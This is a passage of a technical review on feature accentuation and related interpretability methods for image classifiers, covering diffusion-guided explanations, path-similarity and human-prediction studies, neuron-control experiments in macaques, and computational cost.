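Hamblin and colleagues argue that, because accentuation uses neither a generator nor a robust classifier, its pictures are attributable only to the model under study. A guided diffusion step shows what they are worried about. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which the image moves is

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right comes from the generator and the second from the classifier. The generator's term can add things that the classifier doesn't use. If most of the zebras in the generator's training photographs stand in dry grass, it may draw dry grass around the new stripes, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass. The generator's term can also remove things that affect the classifier's response. For example, an ordinary classifier may respond to a faint texture that no photograph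 contains, and a generator tends to smooth that texture away.

The correction with a robust classifier is a third source of what appears in the picture. When the two classifiers' gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, the direction of each step combines 0.87 parts of the studied classifier's gradient with 0.5 parts of a perpendicular direction from the robust classifier. In the ladybug example, the picture hardly changed without this perpendicular part and gained visible weevil features with it, but the probability of "weevil" was 0.99 in both cases. We therefore can't conclude from this probability that the Swin transformer needed those features.

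Robust classifiers also rely on different evidence from ordinary ones. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein generated images to which a robust transformer gave a high probability and its ordinary counterpart gave none. The objects in these images kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Using a robust classifier may therefore add shapes to a picture meant to explain an ordinary classifier's response to texture.

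*DiG-IN* does not use a robust classifier, but it explicitly relies on what Stable Diffusion has learned. To turn a dog at the beach into a cat, it has a language model describe the photograph, replaces "dog" with "cat" in the description, and has Stable Diffusion draw the new scene, all before the classifier has any influence. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein note that these first pictures often get low confidence from the classifier and change more than necessary. The optimization that follows is meant to fix this, but it starts from the cat that Stable Diffusion drew.

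Supporters of generators have good replies. They can score the final picture with the classifier under study, and the 30-degree rule ensures that every small step raises that classifier's score. A diffusion model without class labels has no information about which class the user asked for, so the classifier has to supply it. The waffle and wooden table examples show that researchers can use real photographs to test a hypothesis that came from a generated picture, and after that it no longer matters where the hypothesis came from. A legible picture may also suggest a hypothesis that a rough one would not.

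Accentuation also uses outside knowledge, because its Fourier weights encode the fact that fine patterns are weak in photographs. They add much less than a generator does, since one weight per frequency can't describe a terrapin or the beach it stands on. But rougher pictures leave more for people to fill in, so viewers may supply some of the knowledge that a generator otherwise would.

Other researchers have tried to make the picture reflect the classifier more closely. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes a method that works directly in the classifier's feature space, treating the boundary between two classes as a mirror. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) object to relying on an extra classifier that has to work on noisy images, so they build the classifier into the generator. This makes the classifier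 and generator consistent, but the method explains that new classifier, not one already in use.

For an existing classifier, the randomization test that Hamblin and colleagues applied to accentuation would help separate the classifier's contribution from other sources. Anything that still appears in the picture when the classifier is randomized must have come from somewhere else. For example, a method that begins by writing "cat" into the generator's prompt could still draw a convincing cat with a randomized classifier.

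## Do accentuated images use the network's normal processing, and do they help people predict it?

An image can mislead even when it comes entirely from the network under study, because the network may process synthesized images through different intermediate units from the ones it uses for photographs. If the terrapin logit rises because of units that are inactive for real terrapins, the image explains little about the network's response to the iguana photo. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found signs of this problem in ordinary feature visualizations. They also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show almost anything.

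### Fooling a visualization on purpose

Geirhos and colleagues built a small circuit into InceptionV1. It includes a classifier, E, that separates photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization. If E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image, the response of the altered unit, A, can be written as

A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE)

where F is the unit's original response, D is the response of a unit that the attacker has chosen, and k is a very large number. Suppose F = 3, D = 8 and k = 1,000. For a photograph, the second term is zero and A is 3, as before. For a synthesized image, the first term is zero and A is 8. Gradient ascent on A therefore climbs D, and the user gets a picture of whatever excites D. In one example this was the Mona Lisa. The classifier was right for 99.49% of held-out images, and the altered network's accuracy on ImageNet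 fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the researchers added a term to each unit that stays at zero unless the unit responds more strongly than it does to any natural image. Feature visualizations usually produce responses this strong. After the change, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy was the same as before.

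The first method would probably work less well against accentuation, because the optimization starts from a photograph and stays near it. But an attacker who expected accentuation could train E on accentuated images. The second method could work whenever the optimization pushes a response above its natural range, which can happen with accentuation because its objective sets no upper limit on the response.

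### Comparing activations layer by layer

Most networks contain no such trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They measured path similarity, which is the correlation between the activations that two images produce in the same layer. If a and b are the two lists of activations, with averages ā and b̄, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

ρ = Σ (a_k − ā)(b_k − b̄) / √( Σ (a_k − ā)² × Σ (b_k − b̄)² )

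The correlation is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern, whatever their scale, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation is repeated for every layer and averaged over many pairs of images. Geirhos and colleagues mainly used the Spearman version, which first replaces each activation with its rank in the list.

The researchers synthesized ten visualizations for each of ten classes and scored their similarity to photographs across the network's layers. A score of 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to a crocodile visualization than to photographs of flowers or pizzas.

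Hamblin and colleagues repeated the test with accentuated images. They took 1,751 photographs that InceptionV1 classifies correctly, from 50 random ImageNet classes, and accentuated each one towards its own class with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, producing 8,755 images. They then correlated each accentuation with the other photographs of its class, leaving out its own seed image because that correlation would be trivially high.

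Ordinary feature visualizations again scored low. Accentuations made with a moderate penalty correlated more strongly with the class's photographs than those photographs did with one another, and Hamblin and colleagues call these accentuations "super-natural". Accentuations made without the penalty scored much lower. Those made with a strong penalty scored very high in the early layers but lower in the later ones.

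### How much of the result is built in?

A score near that of the photographs would mean little by itself. As λ grows, an accentuation approaches its seed image, which is a photograph of the class, so its average correlation with the other photographs approaches the natural level. The penalty also tends to limit changes in the layers after mixed3a, because it keeps mixed3a's output close to the original and every later layer computes its activations from that output.

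Scoring above the photographs takes something more, and the choice of target probably supplies it. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern common to the class, with strength m, and an unrelated pattern of its own, with strength s. The correlation between two photographs of the class is then

m² / (m² + s²)

which is 0.5 if both strengths are 1. If accentuation doubles the common pattern in one image and leaves the rest alone, that image's correlation with an ordinary photograph becomes

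(2 × 1) / √((2² + 1²) × (1² + 1²)) ≈ 0.63

Any method that strengthens what the members of a class have in common will therefore do better than the photographs, and amplifying the class logit is meant to do this.

The gain in the middle layers is not automatic, though, since images made with λ = 0 from the same seeds and for the same targets scored well below the moderately penalized ones. The test is therefore evidence that the penalty keeps the optimization from raising the logit by an unusual route. The "super-natural" score adds less evidence, because one would expect roughly that score if the optimization amplifies class features at all.

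Images that repeat a feature in many places may also score higher, although accentuation is supposed to avoid such repetition. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations position by position, so two photographs of a bird in different corners of the frame correlate weakly even if they activate the same detectors. If Hamblin and colleagues did the same, an image with feathers in more places would overlap with more of the photographs.

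A correlation over a whole layer also can't show which units raised the response. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose activations vary about equally, and ten of them take on unrelated values. The new activations still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the old ones, but those ten units could account for the entire rise in the logit. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that a higher correlation in the last layers does not mean that the activations arose in the same way. A causal test would silence the units that carry the response to the photograph and check whether the response to the accentuated image falls by a similar share. *Feature Accentuation* does not include such a test.

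Correlation with the seed image rose steadily with λ, but the accentuated images most typical of their class were not the closest to their seeds. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that accentuation uses pathways that exist in other images of the class. Accentuating a photograph of an odd-looking iguana may therefore make it more like a typical iguana and lose whatever made the network's response to that photograph unusual.

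The test also covered only correctly classified photographs and their correct classes. The barber shop that InceptionV1 labels a truck is a more useful case, but normal processing is harder to define for it. The accentuated shop could be compared with photographs of trucks or with other barber shops that the network mislabels as trucks, and the two comparisons might give different results.

### What the randomization check rules out

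Hamblin and colleagues also checked the method with the randomization test described earlier. As they randomized more of the network's weights, accentuation first pushed the junco image towards seemingly random targets and then stopped changing it.

The first stage is the informative one because it shows that the Fourier weights, the crops and the penalty don't produce a bird by themselves. But this is an easy test for a method that optimizes a logit. Randomizing the last layer's weights makes the logit a random direction in the layer before it, so we would expect a different picture.

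The second stage is harder to interpret because Hamblin and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 throughout. The useful range of λ differs between networks, and a network with many randomized layers is in effect a different network. The photograph may have stopped changing only because 0.1 was too high for the randomized network. Choosing λ again at each stage would show how the photograph changes under a random network when the penalty is low enough to allow changes.

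### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

Even if an accentuated image uses the network's normal processing, it isn't useful if people learn nothing from it. The usual test is whether people can predict how the network will respond to new images. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the share of predictions people get right with the explanation minus the share they get right without it.

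Geirhos and colleagues proved that feature visualization can't guarantee any improvement in predicting a unit's response to other images. Suppose someone sees the images that give a unit its highest and lowest responses and knows that those responses are, say, 1 and 0. The unit might stay near 0 for almost every image and jump to 1 only very close to its best image, or stay near 1 and drop to 0 only very close to its worst image. The person can't tell which, so they can do no better than guess 0.5 for an image in between, and will be wrong by about 0.5 either way. The theorem covers neural networks in general, and even functions that only rise or only fall as each input increases.

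Real units may be more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues also ran gradient ascent from photographs that strongly excite a unit, which is image-seeded optimization without the distance penalty. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the direction of the gradient turned from step to step. People predicted units better from feature visualizations when the gradient turned less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. Geirhos and colleagues call this result very preliminary, but it suggests that a unit's behavior is more predictable close to the photograph.

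Experiments with people have repeatedly found that photographs help at least as much as synthesized images. In the laboratory study *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that excite a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% of the time with photographs, and were faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants shown a single strongly exciting image chose correctly 65% of the time if it was synthesized and 73% if it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay participants.

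Supporters of feature visualization could reply that this task doesn't test its main advantage, isolating the cause of a response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and chose the copy that would still excite the unit more. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, 67% with synthesized ones, and 66% to 67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture. Simply choosing the copy whose main object was less covered, without reference images, reached 63%.

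In a larger follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did in every network they tested with both. This included an adversarially robust ResNet-50, although its synthesized images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

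Even these accuracies overstate how well people understand the units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the choice task but replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could see what the unit does not respond to and rule out the photograph that resembled it. An accuracy of 80% is therefore further above the baseline for some networks than for others, so each experiment has to measure its own baseline.

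### The accentuation experiment

Hamblin and colleagues asked a narrower question. The photograph that excites a unit most may do so for a different reason from the photograph someone wants to explain, as with the spoon that excites a dog-fur unit. They tested 50 randomly chosen units of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e and built one trial for each:

1. The dataset example is the image crop that excites the unit most, taken from ImageNet's validation photographs.
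2. The target, which is the image to be explained, is one of the 1,000 crops that excite the unit most, out of 2,450,000. Among these, it is the one whose activations in mixed4e are least similar to those of the dataset example.
3. The accentuation starts from the target and amplifies the unit.
4. The wrong answer is the crop most similar to the target that doesn't excite the unit at all.
5. The right answer is the crop that excites the unit most among those about as similar to the target as the wrong answer is.

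Participants recruited online saw the accentuation, the dataset example or no explanation, and chose between the two crops.

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy ± standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% ± 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9% ± 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% ± 4.98 | 22 |

The design solves the problem that Colin and colleagues found. Both answers are about equally similar to the target, and the group without an explanation scored at chance, so the crops alone did not reveal the answer. By Barez and colleagues' measure, utility is 8.1 points for accentuation and 5.6 for dataset examples. People would score 58.4% if they knew the answer in about one trial in six and guessed in the rest.

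The choice of targets favors accentuation because each target is as unlike the dataset example as possible, which makes that example a poor guide. This is a fair test of the method's purpose, explaining unusual responses, but it doesn't show that accentuation would help more than a dataset example for typical ones. The dataset group also saw only one image, although Borowski and colleagues had shown that people do much better with several. A tougher comparison would use another photograph that resembles the target and also excites the unit.

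The table's standard errors of about 5 points exactly match the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of answers. With the three accuracies and n = 98, 97 and 98, it gives 5.05, 5.04 and 4.98. This calculation is correct if each person answered one question. If everyone answered all 50, random guessing alone would produce a standard error of only about 0.7 points. The true uncertainty also depends on how much people and units differ, which the table's figures don't measure.

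Hamblin and colleagues give p = 0.021 from a two-sample t-test for the claim that accentuation led to better predictions, but they don't name the two groups. It can't come from the standard errors in the table, because with those even the largest difference, 8.1 points, has a p-value of about 0.25. At least two other readings fit:

- The test may have compared the average scores of the participants who saw accentuations with those of the participants who saw dataset examples. The difference of 2.5 points gives p = 0.021 if scores vary between people with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. This is plausible, since luck alone produces about 7 over 50 choices.
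- The test may have compared the 50 units' average accuracies with accentuation and with no explanation, which fits the statement that the gain holds "on average across features". The difference of 8.1 points gives p = 0.021 if accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is also plausible.

On the first reading, accentuation beat dataset examples for these 50 units, but the test doesn't show whether it would for other units. On the second, accentuation beat having no explanation, and the same test comparing accentuation with dataset examples would give a p-value of about 0.5.

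The differences in the last column of the table are well within what chance would produce. The counts are 22, 17 and 14, which add up to 53 because of ties, and an even split would be about 18 each. People did best with no explanation on 17 units and with the dataset example on 14.

The group sizes add up to 293, but the June 2024 revision of *Feature Accentuation* gives a total of 298. The standard errors match only if the dataset group had 97 people, so 298 is probably the error. The exclusion rule matters slightly more because it depended on the outcome being measured. Hamblin and colleagues removed participants whose accuracy was more than three standard deviations from their group's average. Removing one such person would shift a group's average by only about 0.2 points, but the difference between accentuation and dataset examples is just 2.5 points.

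### What a stronger test would need

The most urgent change is to test more units. If the second reading is right and accuracy varies between units by about 17 points, an experiment with different units in each group would need roughly 700 units per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference. Using the same units in every group would reduce that number. In a pilot for their own study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features did more to stabilize results than collecting more answers about each one. The analysis should treat both people and units as samples from larger populations, and the researchers should name the main comparison in advance.

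Further groups would show where any gain comes from. One should see the unaltered target, because the photograph itself might help people choose. Another should see the accentuation with the heatmap mask that Hamblin and colleagues recommend. Fel and colleagues used a similar design for their MACO pictures, with separate groups for masked pictures, unmasked pictures, an older visualization method and no pictures.

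A test could also replace the choice between two images with a task that has no wrong options to eliminate. Colin and colleagues had people click on the place in a new image where they expected a feature to respond, or describe the feature in their own words. They also asked those who wrote descriptions how confident they were. Of the six networks studied, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. A test of accentuations should record confidence separately from accuracy, because such vivid images might mainly make people more confident.

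None of these tasks covers explaining misclassifications, the use that Hamblin and colleagues illustrate most vividly. Barez and colleagues define a second measure for this, the share of errors that people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without it. An experiment could give developers misclassified photographs with either heatmaps or accentuations, then compare how many errors each group corrects by changing the training data.

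Nobody appears to have repeated the accentuation experiment with people. The closest later work is Gu and colleagues' study of edited images, but in that study a language model chose between the photographs, so the results may not carry over to people.

With bird photographs from the NABirds dataset and features from DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw photographs that strongly excite the feature. Adding edited images raised this to 68.2%, while adding photographs that barely excite the feature raised it to 73.0%. The low-activation photographs helped more than the edited images in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding the edited images to the strongly exciting photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Any new experiment on accentuation should therefore include a group that sees both kinds of photograph, since such pairs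 are easy to collect and seem hard to improve on.

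## Do the amplified features drive real neurons?

When someone accentuates a logit, the only measure of success is the logit itself, which nearly always rises because the optimization pushes it up. Neuroscientists can test accentuated images outside the network. They use image networks to predict how neurons respond to pictures, so they can accentuate an image to raise a neuron's predicted response, then show it to an animal and record whether the neuron fires more.

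### Encoding models

An encoding model combines a trained network with a fitted linear readout. Researchers record a neuron's responses to several hundred photographs or more and run the same photographs through the network. They then use regression to find the weighted sum of one layer's activations that comes closest to the recordings. The predicted response to an image x is

f_ℓ(x) · w + b

where w is the list of fitted weights and b is a constant. The first term has the same form as the response of any other feature, with w in place of v, so accentuation can amplify a predicted neuron just as it amplifies a logit. Neuroscientists call w the neuron's encoding axis.

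Encoding models are usually scored by R², the share of the variation in responses to new photographs that their predictions account for, but this score no longer separates models well. In their 2025 macaque study, Prince and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of networks with very different designs predict high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. These networks may still rely on different features. Faces in photographs usually come with hair, so a model could score well by predicting a face-responsive neuron's activity from hair texture. Accentuating that model's prediction would add hair to the picture, and recording from the neuron would show whether it responds to hair.

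### One scene, two brain regions

The first attempts used human brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. Prince and colleagues (2024) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of scans of people looking at photographs. They fitted models for the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds strongly to scenes. The network was an AlexNet trained without labels. For each of two people, they fitted the voxels' responses to 500 photographs, allowing only positive weights, and averaged the weights over the voxels of a region, which gave one axis of 4,096 numbers per region.

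They then chose a photograph of several people in a room that moderately activated both regions. Accentuating it towards the FFA axis exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Accentuating it towards the PPA axis erased the people and emphasized walls and other straight-edged content. An earlier abstract, Prince, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, describes the same effect for single voxels and explains why it matters. Neuroscientists usually study a region by finding the pictures that excite it most, which doesn't reveal how several regions divide up one busy scene. The erased people are harder to interpret than the exaggerated faces. The people may have lowered the predicted PPA response, or the optimization may just have used their space for more wall.

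The researchers did not scan anyone viewing the new images. They accentuated 50 photographs up and down along the first person's axes and ran the results through the second person's model, whose predictions rose and fell as intended. They also accentuated towards the difference between the axes of the PPA and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC), another scene region. These two axes are very similar (correlations of 0.92 and 0.82 in the two people), yet on average the new images slightly raised the second person's predicted PPA response and slightly lowered the predicted RSC response. Prince and colleagues call the transfer between people relatively unsurprising, because the two people's FFA axes are correlated. Both models also use the same AlexNet, so if that network represents faces in a way the brain doesn't, both models have the same error and comparing them won't reveal it.

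In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested whether image changes that affect one network also affect others. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially robust ones to the same brain scans, and all predicted the scans about equally well. They then looked for changes to a photograph, too small for people to notice, that shift a model's prediction a lot. A change that strongly affected one standard model had little effect on the others, while changes from robust models transferred better.

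They also let the changes grow until each model's prediction had shifted by the same amount. With a robust ResNet-50, photographs became more or less face-like when the target was the FFA. When the target was the PPA, people turned into background, much as in the accentuated room. The standard models reached the same shift with changes too small to be informative. Like the 2024 study, this one tested the images only on models.

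Other researchers have since used a scanner to test BrainDiVE, which creates images by using an encoding model's gradient to guide a diffusion model. They report in an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* that when 12 new participants viewed the images, the targeted brain regions responded strongly, and more selectively than they did to natural images. But BrainDiVE creates new images, so the test doesn't show whether accentuation correctly identifies what drove a region's response to an existing photograph.

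### Eleven levels of firing

In their macaque study, Prince and colleagues implanted electrodes in face patches and recorded responses to 800 photographs. Face patches are areas where neurons respond strongly to faces, and they lie in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For each recording site, the researchers fitted one encoding model on a standard ResNet-50 and another on an adversarially robust version of the same network. At many sites the two models had nearly identical R² on new photographs.

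For the five most reliable sites, each model then produced the graded series described earlier, with 11 versions of each of 10 seed images. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an abstract on the same experiment, that the same monkey saw the images the next day under identical recording conditions. The score is the correlation between the intended and measured responses, averaged over seed images and sites:

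| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

A correlation measures whether firing follows the intended order and spacing, but not whether it changes by the intended amount. A model that overestimates every change tenfold could still score close to 1 if the recordings were free of noise. Real recordings are noisy, and noise hides small changes more than large ones. Suppose that firing rises in a straight line with the intended level, and let q be the spread of the real changes divided by the spread of the noise. The correlation is then

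r = q / √(1 + q²)

which gives q ≈ 1.65 for a correlation of 0.855 and q ≈ 0.53 for 0.470. With equal noise, the robust model's images would therefore have moved the neurons about three times as much. The second monkey's figures also give a ratio of about three. This is a rough estimate from averaged correlations, and the standard model's images may also have moved the neurons in the wrong order.

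Accentuations from the robust model strengthened coherent outlines, such as the curves of a face, while those from the standard model mostly altered textures such as hair and fur. To compare the models directly, the researchers synthesized "controversial" images, for which one model predicts high firing and the other predicts suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that images designed to raise the standard model's prediction and lower the robust one's reduced firing, and images designed to do the opposite increased it. Wang concludes that the two models share the features that matter for ordinary photographs, and that features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

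Five sites per monkey is a small sample, and both networks are ResNet-50s. Wang extended the experiment to five macaques, with recordings from V3 and V4 (earlier visual areas) or anterior IT, and to ten networks, including vision transformers. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but their accentuated images differed greatly. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed neurons' responses in the intended steps, with correlations above 0.8 for some sites. These images looked more like shapes, while the other networks' images looked more like textures. Robust training therefore helps in more than one architecture. The public record of this work consists of short conference papers and abstracts. In a CV from December 2025, Prince (2025) lists the macaque experiments among his posters and invited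 talks, but not among his selected publications.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, starting from three findings of the larger evaluation. Accurate prediction did not guarantee control. Models that failed at control tended to add fine patterns, which had less effect on neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work, which is odd if they were simply wrong about the neuron.

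Their explanation is that prediction uses the weighted sum w·x for natural images x, while control moves the image along the weights w, whether or not natural images vary in that direction.

Take a neuron with two inputs. Input x₁ measures the outline of a face and has variance 1 across photographs. Input x₂ measures a fine texture and has variance 0.01, so it varies a tenth as much. The two are uncorrelated. The neuron responds only to the outline, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression produced (1, 3). The prediction is then x₁ + 3x₂ and the error is 3x₂, which has variance 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Since the response itself has variance 1,

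R² = 1 − 0.09/1 = 0.91

which is an excellent score. Now move the image one unit along the fitted weights. The direction is (1, 3)/√10, or about (0.32, 0.95), so nearly all of the change goes into the texture.

predicted gain = 0.32 + 3 × 0.95 ≈ 3.16

real gain ≈ 0.32

The model predicts ten times the gain that the neuron delivers.

The example also reproduces the odd third finding. A better model with weights (1, 0) changes only the outline. If it raises the outline by one unit, the poor model correctly predicts a gain of 1, because its error appears only when the texture changes. Controversial images expose the same error. With x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the poor model predicts 2 and the better model predicts −1. The neuron's response is −1, consistent with the suppression that Wang reported.

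Regression makes this kind of mistake because the data say little about inputs that barely vary. In ordinary regression, the typical error of a fitted weight is about

σ / √(nλ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of photographs and λ is the variance of the input. With a very noisy neuron (σ = 3) and 100 photographs, the typical error is 0.3 for the outline and 3 for the texture. Ridge regression, which Wang used in the larger experiment, shrinks the weights of low-variance inputs the most. This reduces the problem, but it can't distinguish an input that the neuron ignores from one that it uses weakly. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes such errors when there are many features and limited data, to predict which directions go wrong for a given number of images, number of features and level of noise.

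One remedy they propose is to keep accentuation close to natural variation. In the example, this means scaling each input's step by its variance, so the image moves along (1, 0.03) instead of (1, 3). The predicted gain is then 1.09 and the real gain is 1. The Fourier weights of ordinary accentuation do something similar for the frequencies in an image, but this was evidently not enough to fix the standard ResNet-50. Its activations may contain many directions that rarely vary in photographs, and one weight per frequency can't identify them.

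The theory also suggests why robust networks control neurons better. If adversarial training makes a network respond weakly to patterns like x₂, the readout can't easily give those patterns much influence. But a standard network could also fail because its features mix shape with texture, so that no readout could separate them. More photographs would help only if the problem is a poorly fitted readout.

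Some evidence suggests that the readout matters. The abstract of *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports that readouts using few features made encoding models up to 51% more resistant to tiny perturbations without lowering their accuracy. Robust training of the network also increased resistance but reduced accuracy on brain data. In the macaque study, however, the robust and standard networks predicted about equally well.

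### Steering neurons with changes that are hard to see

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used much more data to fit a robust network in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded about ten sites at a time in the IT cortex of three macaques and fitted a ResNet-50 using 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, compared with 800 in the study by Prince and colleagues. Overnight, they optimized small changes to new photographs, and the next day they recorded the responses to the original and changed versions.

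They wanted to raise the response of a chosen site, or a chosen mixture of sites, without changing the others. The optimization maximizes Δ·u, where Δ is the predicted change in all the sites and u is the target direction, and heavily penalizes any change perpendicular to u that exceeds a small limit. They express changes in units of σ, here the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, so 4σ covers roughly a site's normal range.

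In one experiment with seven sites and 50 photographs, responses at the three targeted sites rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average, with little change at the others. The first site fired 54 to 294 times per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Each site picks up several neurons, so these are not single-cell rates. When the researchers targeted mixtures of sites, the intended change averaged 2.7σ. That was about 2.6 times the unintended change for a single image, and 4.9 times when they averaged over images, because the side effects partly canceled.

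The model ranked the directions fairly well by how strongly the neurons could be moved along them, but it generally overestimated the size of the effect. Gaziv and colleagues tested one possible reason in a simulation. They replaced the monkey with units from their own network, so the features were exactly right and any error had to come from the fitting. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. Fitting errors alone can therefore make a model overestimate control, as the regression theory implies. Because the study used only a robust network, we can't tell how much of its success came from robustness and how much from the larger set of photographs.

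Nearly invisible changes to the photographs pushed these IT sites beyond their normal range. This complicates one argument for robust models, McNeal and Ratan Murty's reasoning that a good model of the brain shouldn't change its prediction when an image changes imperceptibly. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had already reported direct attacks on neurons in primates, and questioned the belief that imitating primate vision would make networks robust. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore not by itself a sign that a model is unlike the brain. The stronger evidence against the standard models is that their predictions did not match the neurons' responses.

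Gaziv and colleagues can also steer a neuron with nearly invisible perturbations, but these don't show a person what the neuron responds to. Accentuation is meant to make visible changes, such as strengthening the outline of a face, that a person can learn from.

### A faithful picture of the wrong features

The fur that the standard ResNet-50 added probably reflected its encoding model accurately, since the model's prediction did rise with fur, but the model was wrong. Accentuation can be faithful to a model while showing features that the modeled system ignores, and tuning λ or the regularization layer will not correct this.

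When researchers study a classifier, they usually want to explain the network itself, so they don't need to check its features against real neurons. But when people use the classifier to learn about the world, they also need to know whether the features that drive the network matter in reality. If accentuating a disease logit brightens a patch of lung, this is evidence about what raises the logit. Whether the patch is related to the disease is a medical question, which high accuracy on X-rays from the same hospital wouldn't settle, just as a high R² did not settle which features drive the neurons.

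The regression example also applies to explanations of the classifier itself. Suppose the score x₁ + 3x₂ is a logit, so that both weights are correct by definition. In a photograph where each input is one standard deviation above its average, the outline contributes 1 to the logit and the texture contributes 0.3. But the gradient is three times as large for the texture, so the optimization would mainly amplify the texture even though it contributes less. The resulting picture would correctly show what can raise the logit but mislead viewers about why it was high. One could check for this problem by measuring how much each property varies across ordinary photographs of the class.

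Recordings at levels below the seed image can also provide evidence about the original response. If a neuron fires less once a face's outline has faded, the outline probably contributed to its response to the original photograph, unless the optimization also added something that inhibits the neuron. Lowering a logit in the same way is weaker evidence, because the optimization only stops at images where the logit has fallen. For a logit, the nearest equivalent of a recording is an edit that someone makes without using the network's gradient, like the smoothed curtain in the barber shop.

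## How well does the method scale to large classifiers and vision transformers?

Hamblin and colleagues tested feature accentuation in depth on only one network, InceptionV1, a 22-layer classifier from 2014. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, *Feature Accentuation* includes example pictures and, for VGG11, the test of λ, but no path similarity scores or experiments with people. The researchers put the penalty a quarter of the way into each of these networks, chose λ again and kept all the other settings.

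All five networks are convolutional and shallow by current standards. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, in which each token can use information from all the others. Accentuation might fail on such a model because it needs too much computation, or because the resulting pictures no longer make sense.

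### What one picture costs

Each of the 1,600 crops in a run needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The seed image gets the same crops, which change at every step, so its activations cannot be stored and reused. Each crop therefore also needs a partial forward pass of the seed image, up to the regularization layer. If a backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass, and the regularization layer lies a quarter of the way in, the total is

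1,600 × (1 + 1 + 0.25) = 3,600 forward passes

The simplest heatmap needs one forward and one backward pass, so accentuation costs about 1,800 times as much.

By the usual count, a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one image of 224 × 224 pixels. For a transformer, the count follows from its published dimensions. A block that handles N tokens, each a list of d numbers, needs about

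12Nd² + 2N²d

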